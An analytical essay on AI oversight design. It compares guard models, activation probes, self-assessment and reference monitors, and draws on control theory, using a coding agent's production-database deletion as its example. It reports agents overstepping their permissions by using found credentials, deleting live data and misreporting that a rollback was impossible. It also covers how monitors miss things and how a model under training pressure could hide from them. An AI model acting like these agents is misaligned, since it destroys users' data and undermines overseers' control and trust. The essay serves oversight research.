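# Whether Oversight of a Learned AI System Needs a Separate Supervisor or Can Be Internal

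## What a supervisor does and where it can sit

Overseeing an artificial intelligence (AI) system means detecting its unwanted behaviour and being able to stop or correct it. A supervisor is whatever does this: a person, ordinary software, a second AI model, or a mechanism inside the supervised model. A supervisor outside the model can keep working when the model fails, but it may have little information about what led to the failure. A mechanism inside the model has access to the model's own information and adds little computation, but whatever misleads the model may also mislead the mechanism.

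*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "oversight" in a narrower sense. It reserves "control" for operational measures that prevent failures before or while a system runs, and "oversight" for detecting and remedying failures afterwards, together with policy and governance. "Supervision" is its umbrella term for both. Below, "oversight" covers both prevention and later correction, because a supervisor that blocks a command and one that reports it an hour later share most of their parts.

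### What a learned system is

The systems discussed here are neural networks, mainly the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. A network consists of numbers called weights, which it combines with its input through multiplication and addition. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has about eight billion weights. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. The last layer of Llama-3.1-8B produces 4,096 of them per token. The network calculates a probability for every possible next token from the last layer's activations, the surrounding software picks one, and the process repeats until the output is complete.

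Training sets the network's weights. Software runs the network on a vast number of examples, scores the output, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. Later rounds reward the network for answering helpfully and refusing harmful requests.

The program code specifies the arithmetic. The same code can run a model that would delete a customer's database and a model that would stop and ask. The two models differ in their weights, which nobody wrote by hand. Researchers can trace some of what particular weights do, but they cannot check a rule such as "ask before deleting" by inspecting eight billion numbers. Developers therefore learn how a model behaves by running it, and their tests cover a small part of the situations in which it will be used. Supervision during use is meant to address the situations they did not test.

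### A coding agent and a production database

A language model becomes an agent when software lets it issue tool calls, which are commands that other programs carry out. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which runs a rental management platform, met a credential error while working on staging, the copy of a system that developers use for tests. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) reports that the agent found an access token with overly broad permissions in an unrelated file, then deleted the storage volume that held the live production database, along with the backups on that volume. The OECD's incident entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), identifies the agent as Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 and records a 30-hour outage.

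*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes what appears to be the same case and calls the backups unrecoverable, because the same credentials gave access to both the live data and the backup store. But Kaya and colleagues write that the hosting provider restored the data from its own backups. Both accounts could be true if the lost backups were the ones the agent could reach.

The useful moment for comparing designs is just before the damage. At that point, the user has asked for a repair on staging, and the agent has the token and has written a delete command that has not yet run.

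### Four jobs

Someone or something has to notice that command, recognise it as unwanted, stop it, and have the authority to stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess risks, decide and intervene. It lists authority, meaning access or permission to act, among the preconditions for intervening. If we treat assessing and deciding as one job, we get four functions that also suit automated supervisors: observing, judging, intervening, and holding the authority to intervene. The part of a supervisor that detects and judges is its monitor, and the part that changes or blocks behaviour is its regulator.

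A supervisor needs a criterion for judging actions, and the choice of criterion matters as much as the choice of supervisor. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) gives a broad one, which covers any action that permanently deletes files, database records or stored objects when it could have moved them to a recoverable trash. One version applies to file removals even if the command includes a comment that they are safe. Such a rule catches both the PocketOS command and a developer's routine clean-up. A narrower criterion, based on whether the user authorised the particular deletion, allows the clean-up but requires the monitor to interpret what the user meant.

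Two measures describe that trade-off. Recall is the share of dangerous cases that a monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands, of which ten are dangerous. A monitor that flags eight of the ten has a recall of 80%. If it also flags 99 of the 990 harmless commands, its false-positive rate is 10%, and 99 of its 107 alarms are false. Dangerous commands are rare in ordinary work, so even a modest false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones.

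In practice, a system often does some of the four jobs without the others. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) recounts how three developers on one team switched off the approval step for their coding agents, on machines that also held credentials for production databases. Two of the agents issued commands to drop production tables. The tables were scratch copies and no data was lost. The commands left records and may have set off detections, so observation may have worked, but there was no independent gate to intervene before the commands reached the database.

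A person can also hold full authority and barely use it. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, as the company notes, but it also suspects that many users approve them by reflex.

A written instruction to the agent supplies no authority. According to Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the PocketOS agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless explicitly asked. Such an instruction is another input, and its effect depends on the same weights whose behaviour is in doubt. By contrast, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that does all four jobs during model evaluations. It identifies an attempt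 to escape the test environment, blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

### Who constrains, who can tamper, and when

In hierarchical control, a higher-level component limits what a lower-level one may do. The higher-level component need not be intelligent. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) assigns every agent to one of four permission tiers, from read-only upwards, and ordinary code enforces which tools each tier allows. An agent with a faulty configuration fails at installation, before it starts work. Under a scheme like this, the staging agent might have no tool that can delete a volume.

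A supervisor can rank above a system without being functionally isolated from it. Functional isolation means that the supervised part cannot alter, disable or bypass the supervisor. Kaya and colleagues ran small open-weight models as database agents under accounts with restricted rights, and planted an administrator's credential in one of the application's tables. In 24 of 4,032 trials an agent read and used the credential, mostly after the database had refused a command. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 20 of the 70 trials in which it came across the credential. The permission system ranked above the agents and worked as configured, but in those 24 trials the agents bypassed it, much as the PocketOS agent did with its token.

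In conditional regulation, a mechanism inside the network stays idle until a condition holds, then changes the network's processing. Refusal learned in training appears to work this way. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that adding one pattern of numbers, a "refusal direction", to a model's activations made it refuse harmless instructions. Developers can also build such a mechanism deliberately. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's June 2026 plan to make its model less effective at developing frontier language models. The methods included steering vectors, which are sets of numbers that software adds to the activations. Anthropic expected these hidden measures to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but later dropped them and visibly sent flagged requests to another model instead.

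Hierarchical control determines which component constrains another, functional isolation determines which component can tamper with another, and conditional regulation determines when a mechanism acts. The three are compatible. For example, a small detector could monitor the coding agent's activations, and the serving software could add a steering vector once the detector's score passes a threshold. The detector would constrain the agent, the agent would have no access to the serving software, and the steering vector would act inside the network only when the score was above the threshold.

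### Four senses of "separate"

Whether such an arrangement counts as one system or two depends partly on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory line and its human quality inspector, which a manager can document as two parts or as a single system with a person in the loop. They add that the choice affects how people run the system. It helps to specify what is separate, and there are at least four candidates.

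*Weights.* A guard model is a separate model that judges whether another model's inputs or outputs are acceptable. In self-assessment, a model judges its own conduct using the same weights that produced it. Sharing weights raises the concern of shared errors, which are cases that the supervised model gets wrong and its supervisor also misses. If an agent's weights lead it to mistake a production volume for a staging resource and try to delete it, the same weights may well lead it to approve the deletion on review. Using different weights lowers that risk only to the extent that the two models make different errors.

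The same text can mislead two models with different weights. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent wiped a live database during what Fortune (2025) described as an active code freeze. The agent then said that a rollback was impossible, but Kaya and colleagues recount that the platform's rollback restored the data. A supervisor that relied on the agent's statement would also have been wrong.

For this reason, the classifier in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, without the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic accepts that the classifier therefore sometimes cannot tell whether the agent looked up the name of its target or made it up. Other guard models receive more information, and Anthropic also built a chat classifier that sees both sides of the conversation. A comparison reported in noze's *Anthropic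 corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* shows how much a monitor's verdicts can change when only its evidence changes. The monitor flagged 1% of a model's actions when it read the model's written reasoning, and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. These rates alone do not show how many of the additional flags were correct.

*Training.* A supervisor can learn from different data, or from a different teacher, than the model it supervises. Separate weights do not guarantee independent training, since Anthropic trained both its coding agent and the model that guards it. A supervisor that shares the model's weights can still have a different teacher. Anthropic used a stronger model to teach Claude self-assessment, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), and in the first stage computed the training signal only on the assessment,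 not on the conversation under review. Developers can also use a supervisor's verdicts to train the supervised model. This puts training pressure on that model, which may learn to avoid the verdict without changing its conduct.

*Authority.* A supervisor's verdict may be binding or only advisory. Its authority depends on whether the supervised model can proceed without the supervisor's consent and on who can overrule the supervisor.

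The table places four designs on these dimensions. One of them is the activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations.

| Design | Weights | Evidence | Training | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | Its own | Selected inputs and outputs | Its own, often by the same developer | Can block, if software makes the action wait for it |
| Activation probe | A few of its own, on top of the model's | The model's activations | Its own; the model's weights stay fixed | None until software acts on its score |
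| Self-assessment | The model's | The conversation the model has just had | An added stage in the same weights | In Anthropic's deployment, flags for later review |
| Trained refusal | The model's | Whatever the model has in its context | Part of the model's own training | Over the model's own output only |

### The deletion under each design

With a guard model like Claude Code's, the agent's search for credentials might go unchecked, since plain file reads are on a list of safe tools that skip the classifier. The delete command would go to the classifier, which would compare it with a request that mentions only staging and could refuse it before anything ran. The agent would then receive the refusal and try another approach, and after three refusals in a row the software would hand the decision to a person. The classifier may still be unable to tell production from staging if the command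 identifies the volume by a meaningless string of characters, because it is not given the tool results that would show which one it is. It may also treat a vague request as consent, which is how Anthropic explains most of the misses it examined. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

An activation probe would act earlier, while the model is still generating the command. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B without changing its weights, and propose that such probes could stop generation midway. But their probes learned to separate harmful prompts from benign ones, and the request in the example is benign. A probe for this accident would need training examples of destructive commands issued during benign tasks, and it would work only if the model's activations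 differ in those cases. If the model mistakes the live volume for a test volume, its activations may show nothing unusual.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes self-assessment that happens after the model responds. The software appends a short instruction, and the model returns a brief report on whether the conversation involved a potentially harmful request, what kind, and how urgently a human should review it. The system doesn't wait for the report before acting, so the database could be gone before anyone read it. A developer could instead ask the same question before the tool call and make the call depend on the answer. Self-assessment would then have authority over the call, though the same weights would still produce both. The question would also have to change, because it is about harmful requests and the PocketOS user had made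 none.

Trained refusal would work earliest, because a model that declines to write the command leaves nothing for a gate to block. It needs no extra computation and no access to the database or its permissions. But developers train refusal largely on requests that a model should turn down, and here nobody requested the deletion. The agent would have to refuse a step it had chosen itself, while still holding the mistaken belief about the volume that led it to propose that step.

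## Theoretical arguments for and against a higher-level supervisor

The designs compared so far put the supervisor beside the model, on top of its activations or inside its weights. Control engineers have studied the more basic question of what a supervisor could enforce from any of these positions.

### What a supervisor can enforce

Supervisory control theory covers systems that change state when discrete events occur, such as a machine starting work or a network losing a packet. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) describes a system by *L*, the set of all event sequences that can physically happen. A supervisor can disable some events, called controllable, but not the others. Formally, the supervisor is a function from the sequence of events so far to the set of events allowed next, which must always include the uncontrollable events. The supervisor does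 not choose which of the allowed events happens.

Let *K* be the set of sequences that the designer accepts, including every beginning of an accepted sequence, and let Σuc be the set of uncontrollable events. A supervisor that sees every event can hold the system to exactly *K* if and only if *K* is controllable. *Supervisory Control of Discrete-event Systems under Attacks* (2017) gives the condition in a compact form:

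*K*Σuc ∩ *L* ⊂ *K*

In words, take any accepted sequence and add one uncontrollable event. If the result can physically happen, the designer must accept it too.

Suppose a machine has three events, "start", "finish" and "break". A supervisor can disable "start", but nobody can prevent the machine from finishing or breaking once it is working. A designer who wants the machine to run and never break accepts the sequence "start" but rejects "start, break", which the supervisor cannot prevent after allowing "start". This violates the controllability condition, so no supervisor can enforce the designer's wish, however intelligent it is. Ramadge and Wonham proved that every *K* contains a unique largest controllable part, which for this machine consists of never starting it. A limit of three starts is controllable, however, because the supervisor can disable "start" after the third one and the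 designer accepts whatever the machine does next.

The PocketOS agent fits the same pattern. If every command passes through a gate, the deletion is a controllable event, and a supervisor can let the agent read the access token and still stop the deletion. But if the agent can use the token to call the storage provider directly, the deletion becomes uncontrollable as soon as the agent has the token. The only way to guarantee that the volume survives is then to keep the token from the agent, which corresponds to never starting the machine.

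A supervisor often receives only some of the events. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) restates the standard result that a suitable supervisor then exists if and only if *K* is both controllable and observable. Observability fails when two histories look the same to the supervisor but require different decisions. For example, a guard model that cannot tell a staging volume from a production volume by its identifier must allow both deletions or block both.

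Partial observation also makes a supervisor harder to design. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) states that there is then in general no single least restrictive solution, and that no efficient algorithm is known for constructing a supervisor even when a designer has found an achievable *K*. This supports giving a supervisor more evidence, but has no bearing on whether it should have its own weights.

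### The same supervisor in different places

The theory specifies a supervisor's inputs and decisions but not its location. Ramadge and Wonham sharply distinguish the controlled system from the controller because this simplifies the problem, but they concede that the distinction "might seem artificial" in some computer applications. One can build their supervisor either as a separate automaton that sends the system lists of permitted events, or as a second process that runs in parallel with the system, where an event occurs only if both processes allow it.

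A later technique, supervisor localization, splits a central supervisor into local controllers, one for each component of the system, so that no central component remains. Wonham and colleagues describe each component as becoming a "smart agent" that exchanges information about events with a few neighbours. The combined behaviour is provably identical to that under the central supervisor. *Supervisor Localization of Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation* (2015) extends the proof to supervisors that observe only some events. The localization calculation determines what each component has to observe. *Supervisor Localization of Discrete-Event Systems based on State Tree Structures* (2013) points out that a designer who fixes those observations in advance may rule out the best solution, or any solution.

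For systems that fit the theory, internal and external supervision can be equally good. But the equivalence assumes that each component runs its local controller faithfully. A learned system might alter or ignore a controller placed inside it, and the proofs do not cover that case. They also require a finite model of the system and an explicit *K*. Engineers can supply both for some large machines. Wonham and colleagues cite a patient support system for a medical scanner with over six billion states. Nobody has a comparable model of a language model, or a complete list of acceptable event sequences for an agent with access to a company's servers.

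The case for putting a supervisor at a higher level, rather than elsewhere in the system, is clearest when goals conflict. *Intelligent Management of Mobile Systems through Computational Self-Awareness* (Donyanavard, Rahmani and colleagues, 2020) describes a video encoder running on a mobile processor that could meet a target of 60 frames per second or one of 5 watts, but not both. One controller prioritised frame rate over power by 30 to 1, and another did the reverse. Engineers had fixed these priorities at design time, so neither controller could adapt when the goal changed, for example because the chip was overheating. The paper's solution is a supervisor that leaves the clock frequency to the low-level controllers but changes their targets and switches them between prepared sets of parameters. This is a small working example of hierarchical control combined with conditional regulation.

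A higher-level supervisor uses a simplified model of the level below, which reduces the computation it needs but can also lead to wrong decisions. Wonham and colleagues compare it to a manager whose orders turn out more restrictive than intended because the manager's summary leaves out relevant detail. Designers can add detail until the two levels are consistent, but the high-level model may then become larger than the low-level one. Using a small guard model to supervise a large agent involves a similar trade-off.

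### How much a supervisor has to know

People who argue that a supervisor must match the system it supervises often cite two results from cybernetics. One is the law of requisite variety, from W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), where "variety" means the number of distinguishable possibilities. The law can be illustrated by a table with a row for each disturbance, a column for each response available to the regulator, and the resulting outcome in each cell. If no column contains the same outcome twice, a regulator with three responses to twelve disturbances cannot reduce the number of outcomes below four, because each outcome can result from at most three disturbances, one per column. The regulator would need more responses to get below four.

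A gate with only two responses, "allow" and "block", can stop an unlimited variety of commands, because nothing runs when a command is blocked, whatever the command was. Every entry in the "block" column is therefore the same, so the law's condition does not hold. But the gate cannot block every command and still let the work get done. Wonham and colleagues make the corresponding point about their own theory. Disabling every controllable event is often a trivial solution, so they look for the supervisor that restricts the system least.

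Ashby's law of requisite variety limits the monitor, because a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel. A monitor that must approve deletions in staging and refuse them in production needs at least enough information to tell the two environments apart, and making it more intelligent will not make up for missing that information.

Roger Conant and Ashby published the good regulator theorem in 1970 in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. In their set-up, the state of a system and the response of a regulator together determine an outcome. A regulator is good if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, as measured by low entropy. If a regulator sometimes meets the same state with two responses that lead to different outcomes, it could make the outcomes more predictable by always choosing the response whose outcome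 is already more common. A best regulator therefore varies its response to a state only when the outcome stays the same, so it doesn't need to vary its response at all. Conant and Ashby conclude that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state.

"Model" in the title refers to this mapping from states to responses. The theorem does not prove that an effective regulator must contain an internal picture of the world that it can use to make predictions, although people often cite it as if it did. A fixed table that maps production volumes to "block" and staging volumes to "allow" is a model in the theorem's sense. So is a regulator that always gives the same response, if that response produces a constant outcome. John Wentworth made this criticism in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) and proved a stronger version with extra assumptions. In that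 version, the regulator must store what it has observed in limited memory before it learns which of many tasks it will face. It therefore has to keep all the information about the system's state that any of those tasks might require, which is much closer to the ordinary meaning of a model.

An example in Ramadge and Wonham's paper shows that a supervisor can be much simpler than a full model of the system it controls. A cat and a mouse move through a maze of five rooms, so there are 25 combinations of positions. The supervisor opens and closes doors so that the animals never meet and can always return to their starting rooms. The least restrictive supervisor needs only two states. When both animals are in their starting rooms, either may leave, and while one is out, the other stays shut in. The supervisor does not have to track where the first animal has gone.

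The original theorem therefore does not support having a supervisor share the system's own model of the world. Wentworth's version suggests that a supervisor for a general-purpose agent will need rich knowledge, because nobody can list in advance the distinctions that will matter. The agent's network already holds such knowledge, and reusing it would avoid having to learn it again. But the supervisor needs information about the actual state of the world, which the agent may lack.

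### When the system knows more than the overseer

Paul Christiano's *The Informed Oversight Problem* (2016) considers an overseer that scores an agent's work so that the scores can train it. Suppose the agent is asked to write an original story and copies most of one from an obscure book. The overseer may be a better judge of fiction than the agent and more intelligent in general, but still give the story a high score because it has never read the book. Training on that score makes the agent more likely to plagiarize. An overseer can judge an action reliably only if it has access to whatever the agent knows that is relevant to the action's merits.

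This supports giving the overseer access to the model's internals. An agent's activations may differ when it draws on a memorised text rather than composing something new, and an overseer that could detect the difference would not need to have read the text. Of the four senses of "separate", the argument counts only against separate evidence. The overseer can still have its own weights, as an activation probe does.

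However, even full access to a model's weights and activations helps an overseer only if it can extract the relevant facts from them. Self-assessment may not solve this problem, even though the same network holds the knowledge and gives the verdict, because a network can represent a fact and still leave it out of its report. Training pressure can also make the access useless if the agent learns to arrange its activations so that the overseer finds nothing.

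The argument also depends on the kind of failure. A plagiarising agent has information that the overseer lacks, so reading its internals would help. The PocketOS agent was apparently mistaken about the volume. The missing fact was in the storage provider's records, outside the model, so a simple program that looked up the volume would have given an overseer more useful information than any probe. Christiano's problem is therefore a much stronger reason to want access to internals when an agent is concealing something than when it has made an honest mistake.

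### The regress and mutual monitoring

If a learned system needs a supervisor because it may go wrong, and the supervisor is also learned, then the supervisor seems to need its own supervisor for the same reason, and so on without end. This objection applies to self-assessment as much as to guard models, since both rely on judgements that may also be wrong.

Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) describes an early design for a higher-level supervisor. Minsky divides a mind into an A-brain, whose inputs and outputs connect to the outside world, and a B-brain, whose inputs and outputs connect only to the A-brain. The B-brain need not know what the A-brain's activity is about. It can detect that the A-brain is repeating itself and make it stop, or that it is too focused on detail and push it towards a broader view. A designer could also add a C-brain to watch the B-brain.

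Minsky's example also suggests why the regress need not be endless. Detecting repetition is much easier than acting well in the world, so the B-brain can be simpler than the A-brain and fail in fewer ways. If each level is simpler than the one below, the chain can end at a component that people can check by hand, such as a few lines of code that deny a staging agent any tool for deleting volumes. But the simple checks at the top will catch only simple faults. A B-brain that looks for repetition can stop an agent that tries the same failing command fifty times, though it would miss a single well-formed command aimed at the wrong volume.

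Catriona Kennedy's reply is to do without a top level. In *Autonomous Recovery from Hostile Code Insertion Using Distributed Reflection* (2003), Kennedy and Aaron Sloman describe a system whose components observe and protect one another in a loop, so every component has a supervisor without an infinite chain of them. Some components compare records of the system's execution, including the execution of the monitors themselves, with a learned model of its normal activity. In a simple simulated world, the system recovered from certain attacks on its code even when the attack had also disabled some of its monitors.

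Mutual monitoring protects best against faults that affect one component at a time. If none of the monitors can detect a certain kind of fault, each will report that the others are behaving normally even when they all have it. Such shared errors are a particular concern when all the monitors run on one network's weights. When two monitors flag each other as faulty, something has to determine which is right, and a component that can repair another can also damage it. A third monitor can settle a dispute between two if its errors are independent of theirs.

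Control theory supports Kennedy's position in part. Localized controllers run without any component ranking above the others, so a top level is not logically necessary. But a designer derives these controllers from a central supervisor before the system runs. If designers instead build a separate supervisor for each rule, the supervisors can block one another and stop the whole system. Wonham and colleagues write that preventing this typically takes global coordination, which can be as hard to compute as the central supervisor it was meant to replace. They also cite a proof that the general problem is undecidable when several supervisors with partial views communicate with a delay, meaning that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a working arrangement exists.

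### GRACE and the separation of moral reasoning

Recent proposals for AI agents take positions on these issues, often without using the older vocabulary. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing an agent into three parts. A moral module applies explicit logical rules to the current situation to derive a set of permitted types of action, such as "report a risk of harm". A decision module, which contains the original AI agent, chooses a concrete action that serves its task within those limits. A guard then checks whether the action belongs to a permitted type, and can reject it and request another.

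They argue for separation because of what they call the flattening problem. A single trained network merges judgments about what would achieve the goal with judgments about what is permissible, so outsiders can no longer see which of the two determined a decision. That makes the network hard to audit, hard for affected people to challenge, and impossible to verify one part at a time. With separate modules, a human adviser who finds a bad decision can tell whether the rule was wrong or the system failed to follow a correct rule.

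In the worked example, a patient writes to an AI therapist that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The moral module has a rule that protects private data, including the patient's location, so the agent does nothing. The human adviser objects that the agent should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm, and the moral module adds a rule that reporting such a risk overrides privacy. If the agent then tries to call for help, the guard can reject any number that does not belong to an emergency service.

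The hard part of this design is deciding whether a concrete action falls under an abstract type. The rule "do not destroy live data" is easy to write, but applying it to the PocketOS command requires knowing what the volume contains. Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that the guard's check may be "probabilistic at best" in some settings, and they allow neural components to interpret what the guard observes. The guard's logic may therefore be verifiable while its perception is as fallible as the agent's. They reply that the guard can remain symbolic at its core, with guarantees that depend on the application, and that formal methods could generate its checks directly from the rules. This reduces the number of judgments a learned component can get wrong, but whether the PocketOS volume holds live data is still one of them.

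Another weakness is how the design handles conflicting rules. In a variant of the example, the patient also asks the agent not to intervene. The moral module has no priority between following this wish and reporting the risk, so it passes both options to the decision module, which chooses. The supervised component therefore makes the final choice on the most difficult question, at least until the adviser adds a new priority. Jahn and colleagues regard this as a sensible use of the agent's flexibility, since it can estimate how serious the risk is. They mention two proof-of-concept implementations and leave evaluating the full design to later work.

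*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) raises a difficulty for any supervisor that checks actions one by one. In its example, an AI secretary declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal is reasonable on its own, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on students who need supervision, which the head would never have approved. The paper recommends that people specify purposes, limits and conditions for escalation beforehand, and revise them after inspecting what the agent has done. It classes GRACE, which Baum also worked on, as *internal* containment because GRACE's modules sit within the agent's decision process, and treats it as complementary to training and to external barriers such as sandboxes. The modules are still external to the underlying language model.

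*Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) offers another answer to accumulated harm, a filter between an agent and its actuators that needs no access to the agent's internals. The filter replaces the proposed action with the one that minimises the squared distance from the proposal plus η times the severity of any violation, where η sets the strength of the correction. The paper also adds up violations over time so that an auditor can see a slow drift.

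Suppose a vehicle proposes a speed of 60 where the limit is 50, and severity is the excess over the limit. With η at 10, the filter chooses 55, which is still too fast. It reaches 50 only when η is at least 20. Batzorig and colleagues present this graduated correction as an advantage for soft norms like fairness, but a supervisor guarding against irreversible damage needs a hard limit. The method also relies on nearby alternatives, such as a slightly lower speed, and a command to delete a volume has no obvious alternative that is only slightly less destructive.

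### The superego agent

*Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) uses a second AI agent, the superego, to check the first agent's plans. Users choose written rule sets, such as a company's code of ethics or a religious dietary law, and set how strictly each applies on a scale from 1 to 5. Before the first agent can act, an enforcement component intercepts its plan, and the superego compares the plan with these rules and with a minimum ethical standard that users cannot switch off. The superego can allow the plan, block it, suggest a change or ask the user.

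Watson and colleagues choose a separate supervisor, or "superego", over internal supervision for practical reasons concerning weights and training. Training the rules into the model would let one network plan and check in a single pass, but it would take much data and computing power, and developers would have to fit the user's particular values into the weights. A separate superego works with existing models, can be updated by editing text, and can supervise the whole system, including outside tools and databases that an internal mechanism might not cover. Watson and colleagues also favour sharing evidence with the superego, which may read the inner agent's written reasoning as well as its plans.

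Watson and colleagues identify two drawbacks of this design. Coordinating two agents takes extra computation, and the superego must remain capable enough to notice when a plan's purpose is disguised. To limit the computation, they propose a low-computation initial screen that reserves close scrutiny for suspicious cases. The second drawback is more serious, and the screen makes it worse because a well-disguised plan does not look suspicious. As in Christiano's problem, the supervisor may be less informed than the agent. A stronger superego would help, but if it runs on the same underlying model as the inner agent, the two may share errors.

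In the reported results, the added layer reduced harm scores on standard tests by up to 98.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request in the harmful part of the AgentHarm benchmark. These results support the claim that an added layer can stop harmful requests. They do not establish that the layer has to be separate, because that would require a comparison with the same rules trained into the model.

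### The case for internal structure

*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) argues for the opposite approach. It compares reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual training method in which people's ratings supply the reward, to a city without property rights or traffic rules, where order depends on a policeman watching every transaction. The method becomes less effective as agents take thousands of steps that nobody can review. It also rewards the appearance of good behaviour, since the easiest way to satisfy evaluators may be to exploit what they overlook.

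Chai would instead build an AI system from modules for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation that compete for computing resources. A table of adjustable numbers sets how strongly each module supports or restrains the others. If the system is about to invent a plausible answer to save effort, the knowledge module detects a conflict with its stored facts and penalizes the module that took the shortcut, and the rules module penalizes the module that produced the invention. Over time, those modules receive fewer resources when they fabricate, so honest computation becomes the better strategy. Each module has its own parameters, but no external component has to judge the answer.

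The example works because fabricated records make the system's own later reasoning worse. Deleting a customer's database instead harms someone outside the system, as a factory's pollution harms its neighbours, so competition among the modules would not reflect the harm. Chai anticipates this objection and replies that social norms also discourage behaviour without putting a price on it, and that a permanent link through which the rules module restrains exploration can do the same. That still leaves the content of the rules to be settled. Somebody must decide that customers' data matters and make sure the rules module detects threats to it, and Chai accepts that the framework does not determine which values to build in.

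Chai also acknowledges that the system could settle into bad equilibria. The modules might converge on bland, noncommittal answers that require few resources and provoke no conflict, or the rules module might lose resources until it no longer restrains anything. Chai therefore aims for a system that people can correct. Human monitors watch how resources shift among the modules and adjust the structure when it drifts, a role Chai calls "a permanent structural requirement". The design thus still has an external supervisor with authority over the whole system. This supervisor has less to review because it follows a few indicators instead of every output, but those indicators could look normal while the system carries out a single disastrous command.

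## Isolation in computer security and safety engineering

In Chai's design, the rules module can lose resources until it no longer restrains anything. Computer security engineers have worked since the early 1970s on the more general problem of protecting a control from whatever it controls.

### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) considers a malicious user who has legitimate access and can run any program on the machine. A barrier around the computer does not stop this user, who is already inside it. An AI agent with valid credentials is in a similar position.

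Anderson proposes a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the user may do. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. In the staging agent's row, the cell for the staging volume might contain "read, write, delete", and the cell for the production volume might be empty.

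The mechanism must meet three requirements. It must be tamper-proof, because a check cannot protect against a program that can alter it. It must always be invoked, because any program that skips the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to be just as trustworthy. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case. The first two requirements amount to functional isolation, while the third concerns whether anyone can justify relying on the monitor.

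Anderson shows how GCOS III, a commercial operating system, failed. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but suspended this check whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not have helped, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse. Testers had also broken into it several times. Anderson gives a failed break-in little weight as evidence of safety, because it leaves the system's security unknown. The safety of a language model is likewise unknown when testers have tried and failed to make it misbehave.

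Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, apply Anderson's criteria to coding agents and conclude that rules written in the prompt meet none of them. They argue that the monitor has to be outside the model, but their experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI show that this is not enough. The access checks were outside the model but attached to individual tools, so they were not always invoked, and a file write that the file tool refused could still go through the command shell.

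*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) comes closer to Anderson's standard. Its monitor runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, records what the command asks the operating system to do, and keeps the changes only if the policy allows them. Suppose an agent may upload a status report but not a confidential inventory. If it copies the inventory into the report, Tether labels the report as sensitive and blocks the next upload of it, even though it allowed the identical command earlier. The policy is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so policy writers can prove properties such as "no network access after reading a sensitive file". On two sets of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack within its scope, with false-positive rates of 2.3% and 5.0%.

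Tether's scope excludes attacks that break no rule about the flow of data. This probably includes an attack in which an agent writes a subtly wrong calculation into a file it is allowed to edit. Tether also cannot trace what happens inside an external database, so it can block database requests but not make fine distinctions between them.

Proofs about monitors depend on assumptions of this kind. The main proof in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) assumes nothing about how the language model behaves, but it assumes that the monitor intercepts the relevant events and interprets them correctly. The verified core of *Agenra* (2026), another monitor for agents, checks that an approval exists and assumes that the reviewer judged correctly. In the PocketOS deletion, such a monitor could have guaranteed that no volume was deleted without approval, but not that the approver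 knew which volume was live.

### A monitor inside the program

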